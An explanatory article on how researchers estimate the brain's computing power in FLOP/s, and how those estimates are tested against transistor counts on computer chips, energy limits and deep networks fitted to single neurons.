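# Testing estimates of the brain's computing power against comparisons of biological and artificial circuits

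## What a brain-compute estimate claims and what would test it

A brain-compute estimate is an estimate of the computing power sufficient to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Researchers usually state it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a format akin to scientific notation. Researchers often write these large figures in shorthand, where 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros.

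The roboticist Hans Moravec published a well-known estimate in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later added several more. Both wanted to forecast when computer hardware would catch up with the brain, and forecasters of AI progress still use such figures. AI Impacts' survey page, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, gives a range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at 1e14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4e17. The graphics processor is therefore a hundred times faster than the lowest estimate requires, while Fugaku is more than ten billion times too slow for the highest.

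Nobody can measure the brain's FLOP/s directly, so researchers have tested estimates of it indirectly. They have tried the counting methods on computer chips, fitted artificial neural networks to recordings of neurons, simulated the nervous systems of small animals, and given animals and machines the same task. What researchers can learn from these checks depends on what the estimate means.

### Neurons, synapses and artificial networks

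The human brain contains roughly 1e11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive mostly on its branches, called dendrites, and push that voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and change the voltage of the next neuron. The synaptic weight is the expected size of that change. This weight shifts with experience, and neuroscientists often treat such shifts as the core of learning.

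An artificial network is a trained computer model that follows the same outline in a much simpler form. Its units sum weighted inputs and apply a non-linear function to the total. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers can count the FLOPs such a network uses, since each active connection requires about one multiplication and one addition. Shiller (2026) explains in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that a brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so estimating its FLOP/s requires translating what neurons do into what computers do.

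### Four methods of estimation

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, and consulted more than 30 experts. He considers four ways of making the translation:

- The mechanistic method counts neurons, synapses and spikes and assigns each event a cost in FLOPs.
- The functional method finds an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales its cost up to the whole brain.
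- The limit method takes the brain's energy budget and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, and derives an upper bound from the two.
- The communication method infers the brain's computing capacity from the rate at which it moves information between its parts.

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method. The functional estimates strike him as weak evidence, and he did not vet the communication estimates.

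### The mechanistic count

The count starts with synapses. Most estimates give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 of them, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. The rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse is less certain. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 energy analysis by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex and calculated that 1.8 per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

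The estimate then assigns a number of FLOPs to each spike that arrives at a synapse. The lowest plausible number is one, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This leaves out how the spike's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for other complications. The estimates he reviews suggest that a synapse distinguishes only a few bits' worth of strengths, so he also guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, rather than the 16 or 32 bits per number that computers commonly use.

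The other large part of the estimate is computing whether each neuron fires. A model has to do this at short, regular intervals whether or not a spike results, so the compute required depends on the number of time steps per second. One ReLU every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A two-equation model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cortical cells, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 1e4 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e6 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

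| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Synaptic transmission (product of the three), FLOP/s** | **1e13** | **1e17** |
| Neurons | 1e11 | 1e11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 1e2 | 1e6 |
| **Firing decisions (product of the two), FLOP/s** | **1e13** | **1e17** |

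The two products match because two differences roughly cancel. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but the model updates each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, while a synapse receives a spike once a second or less.

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse, which gives the same range again. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, the non-neuronal cells known as glia, and direct electrical contacts between cells. He expects some of them to matter for behaviour, but judges that they are too slow, too imprecise or too rare to raise the total much. Three items of 1e13 to 1e17 add up to 3e13 to 3e17, but he leaves the total at 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

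How often a model updates its synapses affects this total more than any of the biological measurements. The estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, even at one FLOP per update, the total would be at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found the same sensitivity when they estimated the computation needed to simulate several animals' brains. Updating synapses only when spikes arrived, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, cut their totals by several orders of magnitude. Detailed computation inside the dendrites could also raise the figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his own shorter summary, gives reasons the figure could be lower: neurons are noisy and partly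 redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch to remove inefficiencies. He finds the arguments for lower figures more compelling than those for higher ones.

His conclusion draws on all four methods. He thinks it more likely than not that a computer with suitable software could match the brain's performance at 1e15 FLOP/s, and puts the chance that it would need more than 1e21 at under 10%. These are his personal probabilities, and he notes that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is a significant assumption, because Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

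### Sufficient, minimum, equivalent

People can use a figure such as 1e15 FLOP/s to make three different claims. The first is that this speed is sufficient, meaning that a computer this fast, with suitable software, could do any cognitive task the brain can do. The second, stronger claim is that this speed is the minimum, so no slower computer could do the same, whatever its software. The third is that the figure is "equivalent" to the brain, as if the brain had a speed in FLOP/s just as it has a weight.

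Carlsmith defends only the claim of sufficiency, and explains the difference with a bridge. If an existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one. A better design might need far fewer, but counting the bricks in the existing bridge doesn't show how many fewer.

The reasoning applies to brains because a claim of sufficiency needs only one design that works. A computer model that reproduced everything relevant in the brain's signalling would be such a design, however wasteful, so a generous estimate of the computing power it needs would still be sufficient. To establish a minimum, someone would have to rule out every possible program that uses less, including programs nobody has thought of, and studying one example cannot do that. Carlsmith reports a possible exception but does not investigate it. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on the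 report, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a count of the brain's resources would be close to the minimum for those tasks.

The two claims also differ in how evidence bears on them. If engineers built a machine that ran at a tenth of the estimated speed and matched people at every cognitive task, they would confirm that the estimate was sufficient and refute the claim that it was the minimum. A claim of sufficiency is therefore easier to support than a claim about the minimum. Failed attempts to build a capable machine with the full estimated speed would do little to refute either claim, because the software might be at fault.

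"Equivalent" is harder to define. If the old bridge is made of steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks. Carlsmith finds four things people might mean: the FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any method; the FLOP/s required by a system that also works in a brain-like way; the FLOP/s required by a system that realistic training and engineering could produce; or some further analogy with human-built computers. Each would give a different number. It is easy to slip from one claim to another. The forecasting paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarises his result as 1e15 to 1e21 FLOPS of "computation occurring in the human brain", but his estimates do not assume that anything like a FLOP occurs there. A reader who takes 1e15 as the amount of computing a brain does may expect AI systems to need at least as much, which does not follow from a claim about how much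 is sufficient.

### How far apart the published figures lie

Estimates differ partly because they serve different purposes. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at increasing levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as something that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level, which requires more than matching its performance. In 2018, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules in real time. By contrast, the engineer Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain passes signals between neurons, then converted that to a rate of arithmetic using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in a handful of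 supercomputers.

New estimates keep appearing. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) modelled small groups of neurons on the surface of a sphere, an arrangement that minimises energy use, and based a theory of the whole brain on the firing patterns they observed. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) took a brain figure from earlier reviews to use as a yardstick for the computing power of civilisations.

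| Estimate | FLOP/s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 1e14 (calculations per second) | Functional, from the retina |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 1e18, 1e22, 1e25 | Emulation at the three levels their workshop thought most plausible |
| Markram, 2018 | 4e29 | Real-time molecular simulation |
| Drexler, 2019 | under 1e15 | Functional, from several AI systems |
| AI Impacts | 9e15 to 3.4e17 | Communication |
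| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e13 to 1e17 | Mechanistic |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | 6.24e18 | Theory built on small simulated groups of neurons |
| Shiller, 2026 | 1e15 | Adopted from Carlsmith |
| Sharma, 2026 | 1e15 to 1e17, central value 1e16 | Earlier reviews |

Sources disagree even on the upper end of the roadmap's range. Zanichelli and colleagues give the range as 1e15 to 1e30, while Carlsmith cites 1e43 for a model that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody seems to think that ordinary thought depends on tracking every molecule, so figures this large are of little use for judging task performance. The serious disagreement is over estimates between roughly 1e13 and 1e22, and it comes from uncertainty about which biological details matter. Sharma writes that the amount of computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". Counting spikes at synapses gives the low end of his range,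 and adding dendrites, slow chemical signals and glia raises the total by orders of magnitude.

Much of the agreement among estimates around 1e15 and 1e16 comes from shared sources and methods. Shiller took his number from Carlsmith, and Sharma relied on reviews that count synaptic events in much the same way. Carlsmith raises the same problem with the older literature, where many authors multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate. He notes that if that basic approach is wrong, none of their figures is a good guide. Ma and Guo's estimate is more independent, and it is over 6,000 times Carlsmith's best guess of 1e15. But it assumes that the whole brain stores and processes information in the patterns they found, and their main simulations contain five or ten neurons.

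### From an estimate to a prediction

An estimate of the whole brain's needs becomes testable when someone applies it to a particular task that an artificial system can also do. The comparison comes down to one number, the compute ratio:

compute ratio = (C × s × t) / A

Here C is the brain-compute estimate in FLOP/s, s is the task share (the fraction of the brain's capacity assumed to work on the task), t is the time in seconds that the person or animal takes, and A is the number of FLOPs the artificial system uses to perform equally well. The top line is the number of FLOPs the estimate attributes to the brain for this task.

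In an invented case, a person solves a puzzle in 10 seconds using a tenth of the brain, and C is 1e15. The person therefore uses 1e15 × 0.1 × 10 = 1e15 FLOPs according to the estimate. An artificial network solves the same puzzles equally well with 1e13 FLOPs each, so the compute ratio is 100.

Whether 100 is a surprise depends on an assumption that the formula does not show. Only someone who expects brains and artificial networks to get equal value out of each FLOP would predict a ratio of 1. The assumption becomes visible if the true values enter the calculation. Let C* be the FLOP/s that a model of the brain's own method would really take, and s* the true task share. Let k be the number of FLOPs the brain's method takes for each FLOP of the artificial system's method, at equal performance. Then C* × s* × t = k × A, and substituting this into the formula gives

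compute ratio = k × (C / C*) × (s / s*)

The measured ratio is the product of three unknowns. In the puzzle example, C may be 100 times too high, with a true value of 1e13. Or C may be right and the task share wrong, with a thousandth of the brain at work instead of a tenth. Or both may be right, and the network solves puzzles with a hundredth of the computation that the brain's method takes. A combination could also produce the ratio of 100, such as an estimate five times too high, a share five times too high and a network that needs a quarter of the brain's computation. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not confirm the estimate, because C could be ten times too high while the brain needs a tenth of the network's computation.

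Ratios below 1 are slightly harder to explain away, because the true share cannot exceed the whole brain. Suppose the puzzle had given 0.01. The assumed share was a tenth, so a wrong share could account for a factor of ten at most. At least another factor of ten would have to come from an error in the estimate or from a difference in economy.

The remaining inputs are easier to obtain, though they involve choices. Researchers can measure t with a clock. Engineers can calculate A, but they must decide whether to include training, which greatly changes the answer. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOPs per image and took about 1e19 to train. The formula also leaves out the years a person has spent learning to see. "Equal performance" depends on the test, since two systems with the same score on one set of problems may differ widely on another. The task share is the weakest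 input, because brain regions do several things at once and no instrument measures what fraction of a region's capacity a given task occupies.

Repeating the comparison over many tasks helps somewhat, because mistakes about the task share should vary from one task to the next, while a mistake in C stays the same. If the shares were fixed in advance and the ratio came out near 100 for vision, hearing and movement, a wrong share would be an unlikely explanation. The result could still reflect either an inflated estimate or a general difference in how efficiently brains and artificial networks compute. To distinguish between these, researchers need to run the estimator's counting method on a system whose true capacity they already know, such as a computer chip, and compare the answer with the real figure.

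## Checks on computer chips and against physical limits

### Counting the transistors in a V100

Engineers know how many FLOP/s a computer chip performs, because they designed it, so Carlsmith can check the mechanistic method against the V100, the $10,000 graphics processor mentioned earlier. It has about 2e10 transistors, the tiny electronic switches that make up its circuits, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

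2e10 × 1e9 = 2e19 FLOP/s

The V100 actually performs about 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

Most of the error comes from treating a single transistor as if it could do arithmetic. Carlsmith cites circuits that need about 3,000 transistors to multiply 8-bit numbers and more than 20,000 to multiply 32-bit numbers. If 32-bit multipliers filled the whole V100, it would hold about a million of them and perform 1e15 multiplications a second, within a factor of ten of the actual figure. Counting multipliers therefore gives a close estimate, but Carlsmith sees no way to get from 2e19 to 1e14 without already knowing how the chip processes information.

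The V100 calculation is cruder than his brain estimate in one respect, because it counts every transistor on every clock tick, whether or not the transistor switches, while the brain estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. Counting only actual switches would reduce the error by an amount that depends on how busy the chip is.

### Simulating the 6502

Carlsmith's other example is the 6502, an 8-bit processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. Members of the Visual6502 project photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick, at about 1 MHz, gives 3.5e9 operations a second. But each instruction takes two to seven ticks, so the chip completes only a few hundred thousand instructions a second. The counting rule is therefore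 wrong by a factor of roughly 10,000 here, compared with 200,000 on the V100. A correction worked out on one chip would not carry over to the other, let alone to a brain.

The project also produced a program that simulates the chip. It treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Whenever a signal changes, the program recalculates the affected wires repeatedly until nothing changes. In 2010 a version written in C ran at about 1 kHz, a thousand times slower than the real chip. Carlsmith puts the overhead, meaning the number of host computer ticks per simulated tick, at about 1e6. His source, the Visual6502 wiki, describes the host as "perhaps two million times faster" than a 6502, which would make the overhead about 2e9.

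Neither number is a fixed property of the chip. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, sped up one simulator from 0.9 kHz to between 3.2 and 3.5 kHz by rewriting the code. Michael Steil, who worked on the C version, kept improving it and reported in *perfect6502* that the simulation ran 150 times slower than the real chip on a high-end 2014 processor. Steil's later notes give 30 times slower on one from 2020.

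The choice of which level to emulate makes a much larger difference. Wojtowicz notes that an emulator that reproduces a chip's instructions and ignores its transistors often runs faster than the original machine. In *6o6*, the hobbyist ClassicHasClass made a 6502 emulate another 6502 this way, using about 50 instructions for each one emulated. The overhead for the same software can therefore be about 50-fold when emulating instructions and a million-fold or more when emulating transistors.

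### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

To choose the right level for a brain, researchers would have to work out what its parts do together. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience can work this out for the 6502, a chip for which the right answer is publicly available. They treated the simulated chip as an organism and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They simulated 10 seconds of each game and recorded the state of every transistor.

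Neuroscientists often study a brain region by observing what an animal or patient can no longer do when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent on the chip, forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and checking whether the system still drew the first frame of each of three games. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, so the usual inference from damage, that some of those 186 are specific to Donkey Kong, would be wrong. The result would probably not hold for other games.

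The other analyses produced similar half-truths:

- An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them directly controlled it.
- Average activity in patches of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
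- A statistical test of which circuits influence which correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither explains how the chip computes.

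Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure but "do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the microprocessor". Brown (2014) had made a similar point with a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for video.

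Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from microprocessors, since neurons are noisier and more complex, have far more inputs and came about by evolution. But they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford's neuroscience institute, raises an objection that is harder to answer. An engineer can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules. If it does not, the methods' failure to recover the chip's hierarchy is weaker evidence that they fail on brains.

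The damage experiment is also open to criticism. *From Action to Cognition*, a paper on how the brain reuses its networks for different functions, defends such studies in passing, arguing that they have mainly helped to separate mental abilities into their components rather than to find specialised areas. Starting up a video game uses too many components at once to be a good test of whether damage studies can separate them. Jonas and Kording concede that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single operation in an animal.

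### Errors in both directions

Jonas and Kording's study bears on the mechanistic method, although it did not estimate FLOP/s. The simulator started up the games using only the wiring diagram and a rule for how a transistor behaves, which supports Carlsmith's claim that a faithful model of the parts is sufficient even if nobody understands the whole. Their failure to recover the chip's organisation also suggests why such a model could be very wasteful, since a modeller who doesn't know which groups of transistors make an adder has to simulate every transistor.

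A similar reduction in computation may be possible for the brain. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar, who suggest that about ten variables capture the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If only those variables matter for performing tasks, an estimate that counts every synapse is far too high.

The method can also give too low a figure. The 6502 simulation works because engineers know what a transistor does, but neuroscientists have no equally reliable rule for neurons. Even on the 6502, a simplified model can miss some behaviour. The Visual6502 wiki describes a hardware version, built mostly from logic gates, that passed tests of all the official instructions but failed on 16 unsupported ones. Those 16 rely on analogue effects, which a digital model does not reproduce exactly. The failures hardly matter on the 6502, because its manual lists the official instructions, but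 neuroscientists have no similar guide to which effects in the brain are safe to ignore.

Treating a complex device as a simple part can lead to a large underestimate of its computing power. Suppose someone studying a data centre treated each V100 chip as a single simple part that performs one FLOP per clock tick. Their estimate would be 1e9 FLOP/s per chip, which is 100,000 times too low. Allowing one FLOP for each spike at a synapse would be the same kind of mistake if neurons do a great deal of hidden computation.

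### The energy ceiling

The limit method avoids the question of which parts to count. It rests on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. A bit of memory that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a reset to 0 it has only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the entropy of the memory and its surroundings together to fall (entropy measures how many states a system could be in). The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum energy per bit is

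E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, E is 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / 3e-21, or about 7e21, bits per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6e22, but he used an energy per bit less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

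Converting this to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Existing digital circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps, about 512 for an 8-bit multiplication in the most efficient design Carlsmith cites. Another approach counts molecules of ATP, which supplies energy inside cells. The brain can use at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, and Carlsmith rounds the resulting ceiling down to 1e20. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do work as useful as one FLOP.

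| Assumed cost of one FLOP | Ceiling, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| One bit erased | 7e21 |
| 8 bits erased (8-bit numbers) | 1e21 |
| One ATP molecule | 1e20 |
| Ten ATP molecules | 2e19 |
| 512 bits erased (existing 8-bit multiplier) | 1e19 |

### Why the ceilings are not hard bounds

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it does not directly limit how many FLOPs a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith returns to his bridge analogy to explain this. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, we can infer little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks a replacement needs.

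A brain could in principle do a lot of computing while erasing very little information. Factoring 15 into the primes 3 and 5 loses no information, because multiplying them gives 15 again. The same is true of factoring a very large number, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it, even though it takes an enormous number of FLOPs. A computer can perform any calculation without erasing bits if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. As Carlsmith understands it, the extra time and circuitry this requires are fairly modest.

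He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that 1e21 and 1e20 are also more than enough. His main reason is that several experts seemed confident that a useful operation in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace it. He is most persuaded by how much energy the brain's known mechanisms waste. A typical spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 times kT, while erasing a bit requires only about 0.7 kT. The physicist David Wolpert pointed out to him that all this energy goes to passing on a single bit. Hardware that computes with almost no waste is extremely hard to build, and the brain is a poor candidate for it because it is warm and noisy and relies on diffusing chemicals. But Michael Frank, who works on such hardware, thought that some nearly waste-free processes might play a part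 in the brain's computation, though he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do.

As Carlsmith acknowledges, this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. It compares the brain's energy use with a guess about how much useful work a given amount of energy can do.

The ceilings are also very loose, as the V100 again shows. It draws 300 watts, enough to erase about 1e23 bits per second at room temperature. At one bit per FLOP, the limit method would give a ceiling of 1e23 FLOP/s, which is correct but too high to be much use for estimating the chip's speed, since the chip performs a billion times less. The brain may be just as far from its limit. Sandberg cites a simple neuron model that loses about one bit per spike, or 1e11 bits per second for the whole brain, more than ten orders of magnitude below the maximum.

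### Estimates under strain

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is well below every ceiling in the table. Ma and Guo's 6.24e18 is also below every ceiling, but by a factor of less than two in the strictest case. Energy limits therefore do not help settle the disagreement among these figures.

Three of the emulation and simulation figures in the earlier table, 1e22, 1e25 and 4e29, are above the highest ceiling. They could still be correct estimates of the computation needed for emulation, because the 6502 simulator shows that simulating a machine's parts can take far more operations than the machine itself performs. But if the brain needed that much computation for its tasks, it would have to do the equivalent of more than one FLOP for each bit it has the energy to erase.

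Detailed models approach or exceed some physical limits when they are applied to every synapse. Sandberg considers running the Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1.2e6 FLOP/s, for each of the roughly 8,000 synapses on every neuron, which totals about 1e21 FLOP/s. He finds that this is within a factor of 17 of his limit. With Carlsmith's energy per bit, the margin shrinks to a factor of about 7, and a computer that erased 8 bits per FLOP would need slightly more than the brain's whole 20 watts. Carlsmith gets 2e21 FLOP/s by scaling up a network fitted to a single neuron. This is below the 7e21 limit, but it is twice the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic and 20 times the ceiling based on ATP.

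## Networks fitted to single neurons

The network behind Carlsmith's figure of 2e21 FLOP/s is a fitted model, which means researchers adjusted its parameters until it reproduced the activity of neurons. The figure is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range. If reproducing each neuron's activity takes that much computation, the mechanistic count leaves out most of what the brain computes.

### Why a neuron may do more than add its inputs

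The simplest models, known as point neurons, add up the effects of arriving spikes regardless of where on the cell they arrive. In a real neuron the location matters, because dendrites behave like thin, leaky cables. A spike at a synapse near the cell body changes the voltage there briefly, while the same spike far out on a branch changes it for longer.

Dendrites also contain ion channels, pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. Many open or close depending on the local voltage, so one input can change the effect of another. Some channels can set off spikes inside the dendrites. Carlsmith cites recordings from live animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so he infers that dendritic spikes, if they are that frequent, must be important for something.

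The NMDA receptor is the channel that matters most for what follows. It sits at excitatory synapses, which raise the neuron's voltage. It passes much more current when the voltage around it is already raised, often because neighbouring synapses have also been active. Its current lasts for tens of milliseconds, compared with a few for the AMPA receptor, which works alongside it and does not depend on voltage. Several spikes that reach the same stretch of dendrite at about the same time can therefore have a larger effect than the same number scattered across the whole dendritic tree.

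It is unclear how much of this matters for the brain's tasks. Many of the findings come from slices of brain tissue in a dish, and some effects appear only with particular patterns of input. Several experts told Carlsmith that a model with a few dendritic compartments would probably be enough. Some dendritic mechanisms may even make a neuron behave more like a simple adder, by boosting distant inputs that would otherwise fade on the way to the cell body. A neuron may also use its dendrites for a calculation that a computer can do directly in a few operations. For example, the dendrites and cell body of a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seem to take logarithms, add and multiply.

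### A seven-layer network for one cell

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measures a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to reproduce its output. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), reprints the fuller version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 and adds later experiments.

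Beniaguev and his colleagues fitted their network to a detailed computer model of a neuron that Hay and colleagues had published in 2011. The model simulates a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites, from the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch. It divides the cell into hundreds of compartments and uses differential equations to follow the ion channels in each one. Beniaguev and his colleagues gave each of 639 dendritic segments one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs.

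They sent random spikes to these inputs, at rates that rose and fell over time, and recorded the cell's output for more than 200 hours of simulated time. The cell received about as many spikes as it would from 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. It fired about once a second on average.

They then trained artificial networks on this record. For each millisecond, a network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike, using only the input spikes up to that moment. The successful design was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned weights to a window of recent activity at every time step. The first one to fit well had seven layers, each with 128 channels (units that each respond to a different pattern), and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

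This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its spike predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC is the chance that the network predicts a higher spike probability for a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than for one in which it did not.

Several comparisons helped to locate the source of the complexity:

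- For a point neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough, so the method can find a simple answer when one exists.
- When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the pyramidal cell, and raised the input rates to keep it firing as often as before, one hidden layer of 128 units matched the earlier accuracy.
- For one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, four hidden units were enough.

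The need for a deep network came mainly from NMDA receptors acting across a large dendritic tree. The team trained 137 networks of different sizes and counted an AUC of 0.991 as a good fit. When the neuron had NMDA currents, only networks with five to eight layers reached that AUC.

The cutoff matters because a far smaller network came close to it. The best network with one hidden layer scored 0.979 on the full cell and explained 91.9% of the voltage variance. The best evidence that the extra layers captured something real about the cell comes from the 2021 paper's tests on unfamiliar input, such as spikes that arrived in synchrony or on only a few branches. In those tests, the one-layer network explained just 56.7% of the variance, while the best seven-layer network still explained 94.2%.

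When spikes are rare, false alarms can outnumber real spikes even with an AUC above 0.99. To turn probabilities into spikes, the researchers chose a threshold at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. With one real spike per second, that is about two false alarms for each real spike, although some of these may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

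It is also unclear how much accuracy the brain's tasks require. Neuroscientists debate whether the exact timing of spikes matters or only their rate, and Carlsmith guesses that in many contexts the rate is enough. Real neurons also vary in how they respond to the same input. Carlsmith cites a 2014 study by Naud and colleagues, who injected fluctuating currents into real layer 5 pyramidal cells and fitted a two-compartment model to them. The model's spikes coincided with the cells' spikes at a rate of 50%, or 72% after adjusting for the cells' variability. The simulated cell does not vary in this way, so a model can fit it more closely than any model could fit a real cell.

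### From one cell to 2e21

Carlsmith's cost estimate counts the multiplications in each layer. He takes each channel to combine 35 time steps of everything in the layer below:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

The total is about 9 million multiplications per millisecond, which he rounds to 1e7. With one addition per multiplication, that makes 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells. Beniaguev told him that the estimate for the network looked about right.

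Carlsmith did not treat the result as strong evidence for such a high figure. The result came from one study, which no journal had yet published, and he thought a more thorough search might find a smaller network. The network may also have predicted voltages and individual spikes more precisely than the brain's tasks require. But he noted that the true requirement could be even higher if the simulated cell left out something important, and the estimate does not include the computation needed for learning. He considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

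Multiplying by 1e11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most neurons in the human brain are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Human pyramidal cells could be more complex than the rat cell in the simulation, but they are a minority of the brain's neurons.

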